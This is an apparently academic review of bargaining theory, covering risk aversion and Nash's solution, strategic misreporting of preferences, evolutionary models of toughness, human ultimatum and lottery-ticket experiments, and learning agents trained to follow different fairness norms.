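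To see why the theorem holds for Nash's solution, let u be Ben's old utility function, with u = 0 for no deal, and let φ(u) be his new one, where φ is increasing and concave and φ(0) = 0. An extra dollar that raises u by a small amount h raises φ(u) by about φ′(u) × h. Since φ is concave and starts at zero, φ(u) is at least u × φ′(u), so the dollar raises φ(u) by no larger a percentage than it raises u. At the old division, money is therefore worth proportionally less to Ben than before, and the product rises if some of his money goes to Ana.

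*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risky agreements can reverse the result. Suppose a project pays $100, which Ana and Ben divide in advance, but working on it gives Ben an even chance of losing his entire savings of $100. If Ben cares only about his average wealth, he needs at least $50 to take part, and Nash's solution gives him $75. If his utility is the square root of his wealth, he needs at least $56.25 and gets about $77.50. Ben gains from his caution because Ana has to compensate him for a risk that comes with every agreement.

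Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that the theorem is fragile even without such risks. A bargainer is weakened specifically by fear of gambles that could end in no deal or a very bad one. For any bargainer, Rausser and Simon can construct another who is more cautious about all other gambles but gets a larger share against every opponent. Ana therefore learns little about Ben's bargaining strength by watching him choose between two investments when neither could turn out very badly.

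### What happens when both sides lie

If risk aversion costs Ben money, he has a reason to hide it, and so does Ana. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analyzed this as a game in which two people divide a single good and each reports a utility function. Both want more of the good and dislike risk, and they can report only concave functions. Any such function is at least as risk-averse as a straight line, so reporting a straight line is the best strategy whatever the other person does. Both therefore report straight lines and divide the good equally.

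A rule defined entirely in terms of utilities thus divides the dollars equally, whatever the partners' true attitudes to risk. This result doesn't require assuming that a dollar matters as much to Ana as to Ben. The split is equal because their reports provide no evidence about their attitudes to risk, leaving only the money as a basis for division.

The result depends on limiting which utility functions people can claim to have. Gómez (2003) argues in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* that an arbitrator might enforce this limit, but that two people bargaining alone have no reason to respect it. In Gómez's version, the bargainers can also claim to like risk. If their reports imply that both would prefer some gamble to an efficient division, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

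Many equilibria are then possible. If Ana's true utility is her number of dollars and Ben's is the square root of his, the coin toss is worth $50 to Ana and $25 to Ben. Neither will settle for less, so Ben can end up with anything from $25 to $50. The equal division that Crawford and Varian predict is the best of these outcomes for Ben, because only he has risk aversion to conceal.

Committing first also becomes an advantage. Suppose Ana commits to reporting that x dollars give her a utility of 1 − √(1 − x/100), which makes $75 half as good as $100. Nash's solution always gives each side at least half the highest utility it could get from an acceptable agreement, so Ana gets at least $75 unless Ben's report triggers the coin toss. Ben can do no better than $25, even if he knows that she is lying.

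With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) lets two people report any increasing, concave utility function, along with a rule for breaking ties. Sobel considers the allocations they could reach through the kind of trade in Alon and Lehrer's solution if each started with half of every good, traded according to their true preferences, and could not buy more of a good than exists. Every such allocation is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

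In the earlier example with ten apples and ten oranges, Ben prefers apples three to one and Ana prefers oranges three to one. If both falsely report that they like the two fruits equally, any division that gives each of them ten pieces is a Nash solution, and the tie-breaking rule can give Ben all the apples and Ana all the oranges. Neither can then gain by changing their own report. As long as Ana reports liking all fruit equally, Nash's solution gives her at least half of the 20 pieces, so Ben gets at most ten, and he already has the ten he likes best. The same reasoning applies to Ana.

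If Ben alone lied, he could do better. By claiming to share Ana's taste, he could get all the apples and a third of the oranges, provided the tie-breaking rule favored him. Ana would be left with the other oranges, worth 20 units to her instead of 30, a loss that her own false report prevents.

Sobel's theorem gives the complete set of outcomes only for equilibria in which both people report linear utility functions, though they may also report curved ones. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the theorem to more than two people, assuming that everyone strictly prefers having some of each good to having none of one of them. A similar result holds under the same assumption for public goods, which everyone shares once they exist. Without that assumption, misreporting can lead even two people bargaining over a public good to an outcome that is worse for both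 than some alternative.

### How much a liar can take

Ben could try a much larger lie if Ana knew nothing about his preferences. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a liar who knows everyone's preferences can make the standard solutions select any outcome that both sides truly prefer to disagreement. He only has to claim that every other outcome is worse for him than no deal. Fixing the disagreement point from outside does not prevent this, because he can still misstate how his options compare with it.

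Suppose Ana and Ben can divide the $100 only in whole dollars, and Ben wants $99. He claims that he would rather have no deal than any other division, and he must make the other divisions sound bad enough to rule out lotteries that include them. If he gives his $99 a utility of 1 and disagreement 0, he must give every other division −98 or less. Nash's solution then leaves Ana with $1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is meant to be fair, is just as vulnerable.

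Ana can block this lie if she knows that Ben prefers any amount of money to none. He can then no longer claim that low shares are worse for him than disagreement, so the best acceptable agreement for her gives her all $100. If she values each dollar equally, Nash's solution must then give her at least $50 on average. An honest Ben with the square-root utility function gets $33.33. By lying, he can get up to $50 on average if Ana knows that he wants money, and $99 if she knows nothing about his preferences. Ben could make the larger lie believable by claiming to have a better offer elsewhere, since such an offer would make low shares worse than walking away even for someone who wants money.

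If both sides tell this kind of lie, they usually end up at the disagreement point. If Ana also claims that she can accept only $99, no division satisfies both claims, and they both get nothing.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Lying in negotiations*, generalizes the argument to every solution that depends only on the utilities and the disagreement point. If Ana would reach a particular outcome with some honest opponent, a liar can get that outcome by pretending to be that opponent, even if the solution gives up Pareto optimality.

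The incentive to lie can be removed, but doing so sacrifices large gains from trade. One way is to choose a person at random and let that person decide everything. Ben's report then matters only if he is chosen, in which case honesty gets him exactly what he wants. In the fruit example, each partner would have an even chance of getting all the fruit, which is worth 20 units on average, compared with the 30 each would get by trading. Armstrong suspected that only variants of this procedure are immune to lying, and concluded that greater gains from trade come with greater exposure to liars.

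The philosopher Allan Gibbard had proved a theorem of this kind in 1978. Every procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie is a lottery over methods in which one person's report determines the outcome and methods with only two possible outcomes. A shop's price tag, for example, allows two outcomes, because the customer can only buy or leave. She has nothing to gain by misstating what the item is worth to her, but the shop loses every sale to people who would have paid more than its costs and less than its price.

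Armstrong also lists less drastic remedies. Ana can inspect Ben's history or, if he is a program, his code. She can hide her own preferences, since Ben has to know them to choose the most profitable lie. She can deal with many people at once, because a single false utility function is unlikely to work well against all of them. Lying also puts Ben's reputation at risk if he expects to bargain again.

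### Selection by material payoff

None of these remedies applies if Ben sincerely wants what he demands. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to analyze such people, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. Players maximize their own utility functions, but their material payoffs determine whether they spread or disappear. A player who enjoys revenge, for example, will give up material payoff to get it, but the enjoyment brings no additional descendants. The approach is indirect because selection changes preferences, which then determine behavior. Children may inherit these preferences biologically or copy them from successful adults.

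*An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) offers an explanation of why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm. A desire to retaliate can spread if it helps people reproduce more successfully, even though each act of retaliation lowers their own payoff.

Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognize each other's preferences. In an ultimatum game over $10, a proposer would then offer $1 to a responder who cares only about money, and $5 to one who is certain to reject a low offer out of revenge. The vengeful responder earns more and never has to reject an offer.

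In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) doubted that people can usually recognize such preferences, because every responder has a reason to pretend to be vengeful. In their model, players know how many vengeful people there are but not who they are. The proposer can make only a fair offer or a low one. "Egoists" accept either, while "avengers" accept a fair offer but prefer to reject a low one. Avengers care about fairness only when they are the responder, and as proposers they make low offers if that earns them more. Everybody plays everybody else twice, once in each role.

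In this example, six people play for $10 and can offer either $5 or $1. The table shows what each earns from ten games.

| Group | What proposers offer | Each egoist earns | Each avenger earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 egoists, 1 avenger | All offer $1 | $41 | $45 |
| 4 egoists, 2 avengers | All offer $1 | $32 | $36 |
| 3 egoists, 3 avengers | Egoists offer $5, avengers $1 | $38 | $42 |
| 2 egoists, 4 avengers | All offer $5 | $50 | $50 |

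Avengers earn more than egoists until there are enough of them to make low offers unprofitable for everyone. The two types then earn the same, and the remaining egoists can survive.

Avengers do well because they never face themselves. When everybody offers $1, an egoist proposes to one more avenger than an avenger does, which costs the egoist $9. An avenger gives up $1 in each of its N − 1 games as a responder, where N is the size of the group, so it earns more than an egoist if N − 1 is less than 9. Huck and Oechssler's general condition is that N is less than 2/ε, where ε is the low offer divided by the fair one. With an offer of 10 cents instead of $1, avengers would earn more in any group of fewer than 100.

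The single avenger in the top row would have earned $50 by accepting every offer. Refusing costs him $5, but it costs each of the five egoists $9, so he ends up ahead of them. His preferences therefore reduce his income but increase it relative to his neighbors' incomes. Whether they are successful depends on which of the two is measured, and Huck and Oechssler's model uses relative income to determine which type spreads.

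In larger groups, the outcome depends on the starting point. A population of egoists remains egoist, while one that starts with enough avengers can continue to make fair offers. A large population can also consist of small groups that split when they reach a maximum size. Huck and Oechssler proved that if this maximum is below 2/ε and mutations are very rare, nearly all offers are fair in the long run, whatever the starting point. A single mutation can turn a group of egoists into one that makes fair offers, but reversing the change takes at least two.

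The result also depends on the assumption that preferences evolve, rather than fixed strategies. If players inherit a complete plan, such as "offer half and accept anything", the same kind of selection nearly always produces unfair offers. While everyone offers half, responders who would accept anything earn as much as those who would not, so they can become common by chance. Plans that include low offers then spread. Fair offers return only if one mutation brings back responders who refuse low offers and another introduces proposers who make fair ones. When preferences evolve, proposers switch to fair offers without a mutation as soon as there are enough avengers.

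Avengers meet Yudkowsky's criterion and egoists do not. In the model, inexploitable responders can therefore become common without anybody designing them, but only if groups are small or offers are very low.

### Toughness that opponents can see

People often value a thing more once they own it, and judge fairness in ways that favor themselves. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004), Heifetz and Segev considered whether such biases could survive selection. Opponents who see that a bargainer is tough adjust their behavior, which may increase the bargainer's actual payoff. They proved that the population ends up moderately tough under an important class of bargaining procedures.

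A simpler example than theirs shows why extreme toughness does not take over. A seller has an item that is of no use to him. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each buyer and seller agree on the price halfway between what the item is worth to each of them. An unbiased seller earns $25 on average. A tough seller feels that the item is worth t dollars, so he gets t/2 more from each sale but loses every buyer who values it at less than t. His average income per buyer is

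(10,000 + 200t − 3t²)/400.

| Value the seller places on the item | Average income if buyers split the difference | Average income if buyers follow the money rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| $20 | $32.00 | $24.00 |
| $33.33 | $33.33 | $22.22 |
| $50 | $31.25 | $18.75 |
| $80 | $17.00 | $9.00 |

When buyers split the difference, income is highest at a toughness of about $33. A seller who values the item at more than $67 earns less than an unbiased seller.

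In the last column, buyers think the fair price is half of what the item is worth to them. If the seller demands more, they accept just often enough that he averages the fair price from them. The tough seller still loses the buyers with low valuations but gets nothing in return, so any toughness reduces his income. This supports the claim in the 2018 follow-up that a more biased notion of fairness brings no extra money against inexploitable opponents. A biased seller takes more only from the accommodating buyers.

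*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) considers games with continuous choices, such as prices or quantities, in which players can observe each other's preferences. It shows that in almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some small amount of distortion increases the player's actual payoff. The useful distortion may be spite in one game and altruism in another. Natural selection or imitation will therefore not produce a population of players who simply maximize their actual payoffs.

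The seller illustrates their reasoning. With a toughness of $1, he loses only the buyers who value the item at less than $1, who would have brought in a quarter of a cent on average. But all his other prices rise by 50 cents, for an average gain of almost 50 cents. A player who is maximizing his payoff loses very little by deviating slightly, so even a small change in how opponents respond usually matters more. For the same reason, a company can usually gain by hiring a negotiator whose goals differ from its own, if the other side can see the difference. The company could measure that gain by its own preferences, but an evolved bias has no employer whose preferences could be used.

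### Preferences that opponents cannot see

If buyers cannot tell that the seller is tough, they have no reason to pay him more than other sellers, and he only loses sales. Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when members of a large population meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, the population is stable only if it behaves as in a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached the same conclusion in 2007 with a much more general model.

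This does not by itself rule out fair offers in the ultimatum game, since any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium. But *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) found that selection in this game eliminates tough responders unless the proposer can directly observe their commitment to reject low offers. Huck and Oechssler's avengers survive without being recognized because their groups are so small that one person's refusals noticeably reduce what the others earn.

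Poulsen also studied a two-stage version of the demand game, in which both sides make demands and get them only if the demands are compatible. Toughness survives selection for material payoff in this version, and the players may waste almost the entire surplus.

Real opponents' preferences are rarely fully visible or fully hidden. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which players observe each other's preferences with some error, and the population still does not come to maximize material payoffs. They could not prove this in general, because games with imperfect observation tend to have many equilibria, and whether a bias is advantageous can depend on which one the players reach. The economist Larry Samuelson has argued that such models should explain why preferences are observable instead of assuming it. An explanation would have to deal with impostors, because a seller who only pretends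 to be tough could get the higher price when the pretense works and still sell to reluctant buyers when it fails.

### Where the material payoff comes from

These models need a measure outside the players' utility functions. The tough seller who values his item at $33.33 has an average utility of $44.44 if that value counts when the item remains unsold, and $11.11 if only his gains from trade count. The unbiased seller's average is $25 either way. Since both ways of counting describe the tough seller's preferences equally well, we cannot use utility to tell which seller does better. We can instead compare their average incomes, which are $33.33 for the tough seller and $25 for the unbiased seller.

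But economists assume this measure, the material payoff, at the start of their models. Huck and Oechssler assume that fitness depends only on the resource, not on the pleasure of revenge. Heifetz and colleagues begin with actual payoffs and define biases as departures from them. None of the theorems derives the material payoff from the players' preferences or proves that it must be money.

The money rule in the last column, for example, treats the seller's felt value of t dollars as a bias, since the item is of no use to him. If he really needed the item, the same t would be a real loss from selling, and a price of half the buyer's valuation might leave him worse off than no sale. The seller refuses the same offers in both cases, so an observer who sees only his choices cannot tell them apart, and someone has to decide which of his reasons count as material.

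Money may also be a poor measure of what makes a type spread. Suppose the number of successors a bargainer leaves is proportional to the square root of the money earned. A cautious type always earns $30, while a bold type earns $100 with probability one-third and nothing otherwise. The bold type earns more on average, about $33, but the cautious type leaves about 64 percent more successors on average. The correct unit is then the number of successors, and money can replace it only when the two are roughly proportional. Heifetz and colleagues also allow success to mean taking part in a larger share of a society's dealings, which would require counting deals.

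Any of these units can be used to compare agents who want different things, so the selection models support the 2018 argument when the question is which kind of opponent will become more common.

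## Experiments with people: whether bargainers compare money or utility

The selection models require a unit for comparing agents who want different things, and economists assume one. Experiments can show which unit people use when they bargain. Many early experiments tested the Nash bargaining solution, which does not depend on the scale of each side's payoffs.

In 1975, Nydegger and Owen tested this with undergraduates who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Nash's solution doesn't depend on this difference in value, so it gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth 1 cent and 20 to the other, so each player earned 40 cents.

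Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, raise two doubts about this experiment. Nydegger and Owen assumed that utility was proportional to money, and the stakes were so small that the players may have cared more about the social pressure of sitting at a table together than about the money.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf had avoided both problems in a 1979 experiment in which players bargained over lottery tickets. Each player had their own cash prize. A player who got 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning that prize and otherwise won nothing. If a pair failed to agree in time, neither player won anything.

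Tickets make utility easy to measure. Suppose Ben's prize is $3.75. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can assign 1 to winning the prize and 0 to winning nothing. With 40 percent of the tickets, Ben's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. This holds whether he likes or dislikes risk, because Ben has only two possible outcomes and attitudes to risk affect only choices among three or more. A different prize would change only the scale.

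Nash's solution therefore gives each player half the tickets, whatever the prizes. It also predicts the same agreements whether or not the players know each other's prizes, because each player already knows the other's utility for every division of the tickets, and the size of the prize adds only information about scale. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* mention that the prediction also assumes each player cares only about their own winnings.

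The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged typed messages without knowing who their opponents were. Each played four games against different people. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own prize. The last two columns of the table show the first player's average lead over the second, in percentage points of the tickets.

| Prizes (first player, second player) | Most tickets the second player could get | Lead when both knew both prizes | Lead when each knew only their own |
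|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally in every game. When both players knew that the prizes were unequal, the one with the smaller prize got more tickets. A lead of 34.6 points corresponds to a split of about 67 to 33, which gives the player with the smaller prize expected winnings of $0.84 and the other player $1.23. An equal split would have given them $0.63 and $1.88. Equal expected winnings would have required a split of 75 to 25.

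Few pairs settled near the average. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements in these games clustered around two points, equal tickets, which give both players the same utility on the scale from 0 to 1, and equal expected winnings in dollars. Nash's theory can explain only the first cluster. According to *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining*, later experiments have consistently found that equal money earnings attract bargainers.

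Roth and Malouf's design separates money from utility only in comparisons between the two players. For any one player, expected winnings rise in proportion to utility, so an opponent who gets more tickets by insisting gains in both expected money and utility. The results show that people compare their own money with their opponent's. They don't show how people would compare two possible opponents, which is the comparison in the 2018 argument, and they can't show that dollars are the right unit.

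### Counting chips

The equal splits among players who knew only their own prize fit Nash's solution, but they would also occur if people share equally whatever they are dividing. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment distinguished between these explanations by having players divide chips with a cash value. In some games, the first player could get at most 150 chips and the second at most 75, and each chip the second player received left two fewer for the first. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives each player half of their maximum, which is 75 chips for the first and 37.5 for the second.

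Players who knew only the value of their own chips could not compare money, so they compared chips and took about 50 each. On average, the first player was ahead by 2 to 7 chips, rather than 37.5.

In other pairs, both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to the first player and 3 cents to the second. The first player got about 42 more chips on average. Of the 41 Pareto-optimal agreements these pairs reached, 37 gave the players equal chips, equal money or a split between the two.

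Bargainers do not compare every quantity they know, however. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment in which players bargained over lottery tickets for prizes consisting of chips. In one version, each player knew how many chips the opponent could win, but not what those chips were worth. A player with few chips could have used that to argue for more tickets, as players with small cash prizes had done. But the players split the tickets about equally, as they did when they knew nothing about each other's prizes. The player with the smaller prize got more tickets only when the players also knew the cash value of the chips.

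Ignoring the number of chips made sense, because a prize of many chips might be worth very little. In half the games, the player with more chips had the less valuable prize. Dollars are better for comparing two people's prizes because both players know what a dollar can buy.

Roth and Malouf also tested whether players would give up tickets to stay equal. In one game with equal prizes, the first player could get up to 60 percent of the tickets and the second up to 30 percent, and neither player's tickets came at the other's expense. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and only one agreed on 30 each. So most second players did not limit the first player to 30 percent. Ana does limit what Ben gets in the 2018 example, but only because he has made a demand she considers unfair, whereas the first player in this game took nothing from the second.

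### Who has to know the prizes

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes affects the bargaining. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so their expected winnings were equal only if the $5 player got 80 percent of the lottery tickets. Neither player, one player or both players knew both prizes, depending on the condition. In half the conditions it was common knowledge who knew what, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on.

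Roth reports that a cluster of agreements at equal expected winnings appeared if and only if the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew them, agreements clustered at an equal split of the tickets. This is probably because only the $5 player gains from comparing dollars and so wants to bring up the comparison.

The slides also give the percentage of negotiations that failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
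|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Negotiations failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and this was not common knowledge. The $20 player might then doubt that the other prize was only $5, but the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was sincere or a bargaining ploy.

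In the conditions without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes demanded more tickets. They got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they reached fewer agreements. Roth found that these effects canceled out, so their average winnings did not change. For example, if players agree on equal tickets and 8 percent of negotiations fail, the $5 player has a 46 percent chance of winning. If a third of negotiations fail, the $5 player needs an average of about 69 percent of the tickets in each agreement to have the same chance.

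The $5 players' claim to equal money therefore brought them no extra money on average, which is what an inexploitable strategy is meant to achieve in the 2018 follow-up. Nobody had told the $20 players to use such a strategy. Their resistance also hurt them, because they won fewer tickets when they reached an agreement and got nothing when they did not.

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about prizes matters because it changes what people expect their opponents to accept. In their experiment, each participant kept the same prize, either $40 or $10, for all 25 games, and everybody knew both prizes. Some participants unknowingly played the first 15 games against computer programs, which led one group to expect an equal split of the tickets and another to expect about 80 percent to go to the $10 player. Participants then played people from their own group, and each player could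 see how the opponent's most recent games had gone.

The groups' different expectations persisted and led to different payoffs. The prizes alone cannot explain this difference, because they were the same in both groups. Equal money is therefore one of several possible standards, and people may keep to whichever one their opponents have come to expect.

### Acceptance rates in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game reveals which offers the responder would refuse, whereas a failed negotiation in free bargaining doesn't reveal this for either person. According to the meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations*, proposers offer 40 percent of the money on average, and most responders reject offers of 20 percent or less. Some groups are more demanding. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan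 farmers rejected offers of 30 percent.

*Other-Regarding Preferences* (Cooper and Kagel, 2013) reviews experiments with larger sums. Slonim and Roth ran one in the Slovak Republic, with stakes ranging from the local equivalent of $30 to three months' average wages. When offered 40 percent of the money or less, responders refused 40 percent of the time at the lowest stakes and 17 percent of the time at the highest. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, the highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest, and the instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, more than three quarters of the proposers offered less than 20 percent of the money, and responders rejected one of 24 offers.

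These rates can be compared with the acceptance-probability rule. Under that rule, a responder who considers an equal split of $100 fair must accept with a probability below 50/K when the proposer keeps K dollars. The table assumes that proposers care only about their average number of dollars and that responders always accept an equal split, which is nearly true.

| Offer out of $100 | Limit under the rule | Observed acceptance rate | Proposer's average income |
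|---|---|---|---|
| $20, typical experiments | 62.5% | Less than 50% | Less than $40 |
| $30, Kenyan farmers | 71% | Slightly over 50% | About $36 |
| Up to $40, lowest Slovak stakes | 83% for $40 | 60% | At least $36 |
| Up to $40, highest Slovak stakes | 83% for $40 | 83% | At least $50 |
| Less than $20, highest stakes of Andersen and colleagues | Less than 62.5% | About 95% or more | More than $75 |

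(The Slovak incomes are minimums because some of the accepted offers may have been below $40. The last row assumes that the one rejected offer was a low one.)

In the first two rows, a proposer who cares only about money does better by offering half. The responders reject unfair offers more often than the rule requires, so they could accept more of them and still deter proposers from making them. At the highest Slovak stakes, unfair offers earned proposers about as much as an equal split, or more. In the last row, unfair offers were far more profitable than an equal split. Even a proposer with the square-root utility function would have gained by making them, since the limit on the acceptance rate for an offer of $20 would then be 79 percent.

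The rule gives the same limit for $100 as for $100,000, because it depends only on how the proposer values different shares. Real responders also consider how much money they would lose by refusing. A fifth of a large sum is hard to turn down, so people who are inexploitable in laboratory games with small sums may be exploitable in games with larger ones.

Even in games with ordinary stakes, responders don't reject offers below half often enough to make an equal split the proposer's most profitable offer. Cooper and Kagel put the most profitable offer at around 40 to 45 percent. An offer of 45 percent earns the proposer more than an equal split only if responders accept it more than 91 percent of the time, which is above the limit for protecting an equal split. Proposers can therefore exploit responders slightly if the responders' fair point is an equal split, but not if it is the most profitable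 offer itself, since no other offer earns more. We can't determine which fair point responders use from acceptance rates alone.

A 60 percent acceptance rate also doesn't mean that any responder randomizes. It could come from a population in which 60 percent of people always accept the offer and the rest always refuse it. A proposer faces the same odds either way, unless he can tell who will accept.

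The threat of rejection influences proposers. Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot reject the offer. The most common offer was half the money in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. Some dictators still gave half, so fear of rejection is not the only reason for fair offers.

### Strategy or taste

In an anonymous game played once, people might refuse a low offer because refusing is a useful policy in everyday life, because they dislike unequal outcomes, or because they want to punish the proposer. In all three cases, a proposer who expects refusals has the same reason to offer more. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have varied where the offer comes from and what else the proposer could have offered.

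In a 1995 experiment by Blount, which Cooper and Kagel describe, people stated the lowest offer they would accept. The offer came from a proposer who would keep the rest, from a third person with no stake in the outcome, or from a computer that chose at random. People would accept less from the computer than from the proposer. They did not treat the third person's offers significantly differently from the proposer's.

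No policy of refusal can influence a random draw, so a strategic responder should accept whatever the computer offers. A responder who enjoys punishing people would do the same, so the result doesn't distinguish between these two motives. But the details of the procedure also had a large effect. When people knew beforehand that they would be responders and saw the distribution of possible offers, the proportion willing to accept $1 or less from a self-interested proposer rose from under 35 percent to over 60 percent. If refusals came from a settled policy, such details should matter much less.

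Some people also refuse offers that nobody chose. *When Fairness Matters*, an experiment with Black and White Americans, compared offers that proposers chose with offers assigned by lottery. Responders were more likely to reject unequal offers in both cases. White responders treated intentional and random inequality alike, while Black responders were more likely to accept a fair offer if a proposer had chosen it. Refusing an unequal offer from a lottery deters nobody, so a dislike of inequality, or perhaps habit, must explain some refusals.

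Dislike of inequality cannot explain all rejections. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) studied an offer of $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder in a $10 game. They found that how often responders rejected it depended on what else the proposer could have offered. If responders cared only about how much money each side ended up with, those alternatives would not have affected the rejection rate.

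Those offers do matter to a responder who wants to deter unfairness. Suppose the proposer can choose only between keeping $8 of the $10 and splitting it equally. If responders reject the unequal offer more than 37.5 percent of the time, he earns more on average by offering half. If his only alternative is to keep all $10, rejecting the $8 split can't encourage a fairer offer. However, responders who simply resent being treated worse than necessary would also consider the alternatives. *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested two leading theories of such resentment in twelve simplified ultimatum games with nearly 500 people, and found that behavior differed greatly from the theories' predictions.

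Another possibility is that people refuse by mistake, because they are used to dealing with partners they will meet again. If so, experience with strangers should make them refuse low offers less often. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing opponents. With experience, responders became more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one, from somebody else, had been larger. A responder following the acceptance-probability rule with a fixed fair point would ignore the previous offer, so people seem to adjust their standard to how others have treated them.

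## Experiments with learning agents and language-model negotiators

In experiments with people, researchers choose the prizes but have to guess how much each person cares about money or fairness. With software agents, they can also specify the payoffs each agent is supposed to maximize, then calculate whether an opponent gains by insisting on an unfair deal. Such a gain is harder to interpret if the agents do not act as though they want their assigned payoffs.

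### Agents trained to follow different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when two organizations train agents separately and the agents then meet. In the paper's simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 points and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. B gives the higher total, while S is better for the worse-off player. If the players toss a coin to decide between B and S, they average 3 and 1.5 points, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

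The researchers gave each agent a norm, expressed as a welfare function that combines both players' payoffs into a single score. A utilitarian function adds the payoffs, and an inequality-averse one subtracts a penalty when they are unequal. One type of agent learns to cooperate in the way that maximizes its welfare function and punishes opponents who deviate, as in tit-for-tat.

These agents also played a game of collecting coins on a grid. Both must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching color can collect a "disagreement coin". Taking only cooperation coins gives the highest total but benefits one agent more, so under the inequality-averse norm, the other agent may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

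Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents from 0, for a failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible outcome under at least one of the norms. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 if both were utilitarian and 0.95 if both were inequality-averse. When a utilitarian agent played in the first position and an inequality-averse one in the second, they scored only 0.12, but they scored 0.92 with the positions reversed. This is probably because the game favors one position, so each agent's norm favors itself in the first arrangement and the other agent in the second. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

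The researchers then made agents flexible by giving each a set of acceptable norms. If a flexible agent detects that its opponent is following a different norm, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behavior it classifies as cheating. Two flexible agents scored 0.91. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making only the utilitarian agent flexible raised the score to 0.91, and making only the inequality-averse agent flexible raised it to 0.69.

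### The price of flexibility

An opponent can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the norm she prefers. If player 1 accepts either norm and player 2 accepts only S, they settle on S, and player 2 gets 2 points instead of the 1 she would get from B.

Stastny and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose it is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game for both players to follow the utilitarian norm, with payoffs of 4 and 1, and another for both to follow the egalitarian norm, with payoffs of 2 each. Now let player 1 follow the utilitarian norm while player 2 follows the egalitarian one. Player 1 cannot get more than 2. If he could, he would gain by abandoning the egalitarian equilibrium, so it would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot get more than the 1 point she has in the utilitarian equilibrium. If player 1 is more accommodating than this, he rewards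 player 2 for insisting. (Stastny and colleagues state the limit for any two norms, but the argument establishes it only when each player follows the norm that favors that player.)

Armstrong's rule gives the limit of 2 and 1, since each player gets what the other's norm would give them. The players could reach it by both choosing B a third of the time, both choosing S a third of the time, and failing to coordinate the remaining third. This resembles the 2018 proposal for dividing $100, except that a third of the negotiations fail instead of a fifth. Without such an arrangement, the players can do much worse, because each may treat the other's norm as cheating and punish it indefinitely.

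Like the arbitrator's "equal utility", the norms depend on the scale of the payoffs. If we divide player 1's payoffs by four, B gives one point to each player, while S gives half a point to player 1 and two points to player 2. S is now the utilitarian choice and B the egalitarian one. But player 2 gains by insisting on S whatever the scale.

This experiment resembles the comparison in the 2018 follow-up. The agents have different notions of fairness, but the researchers score them all in the same points, much as one might count money. However, most of the training methods require each agent to know the other's rewards, and the tit-for-tat agents also need to know them during play. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, since people have reasons to misreport what they want.

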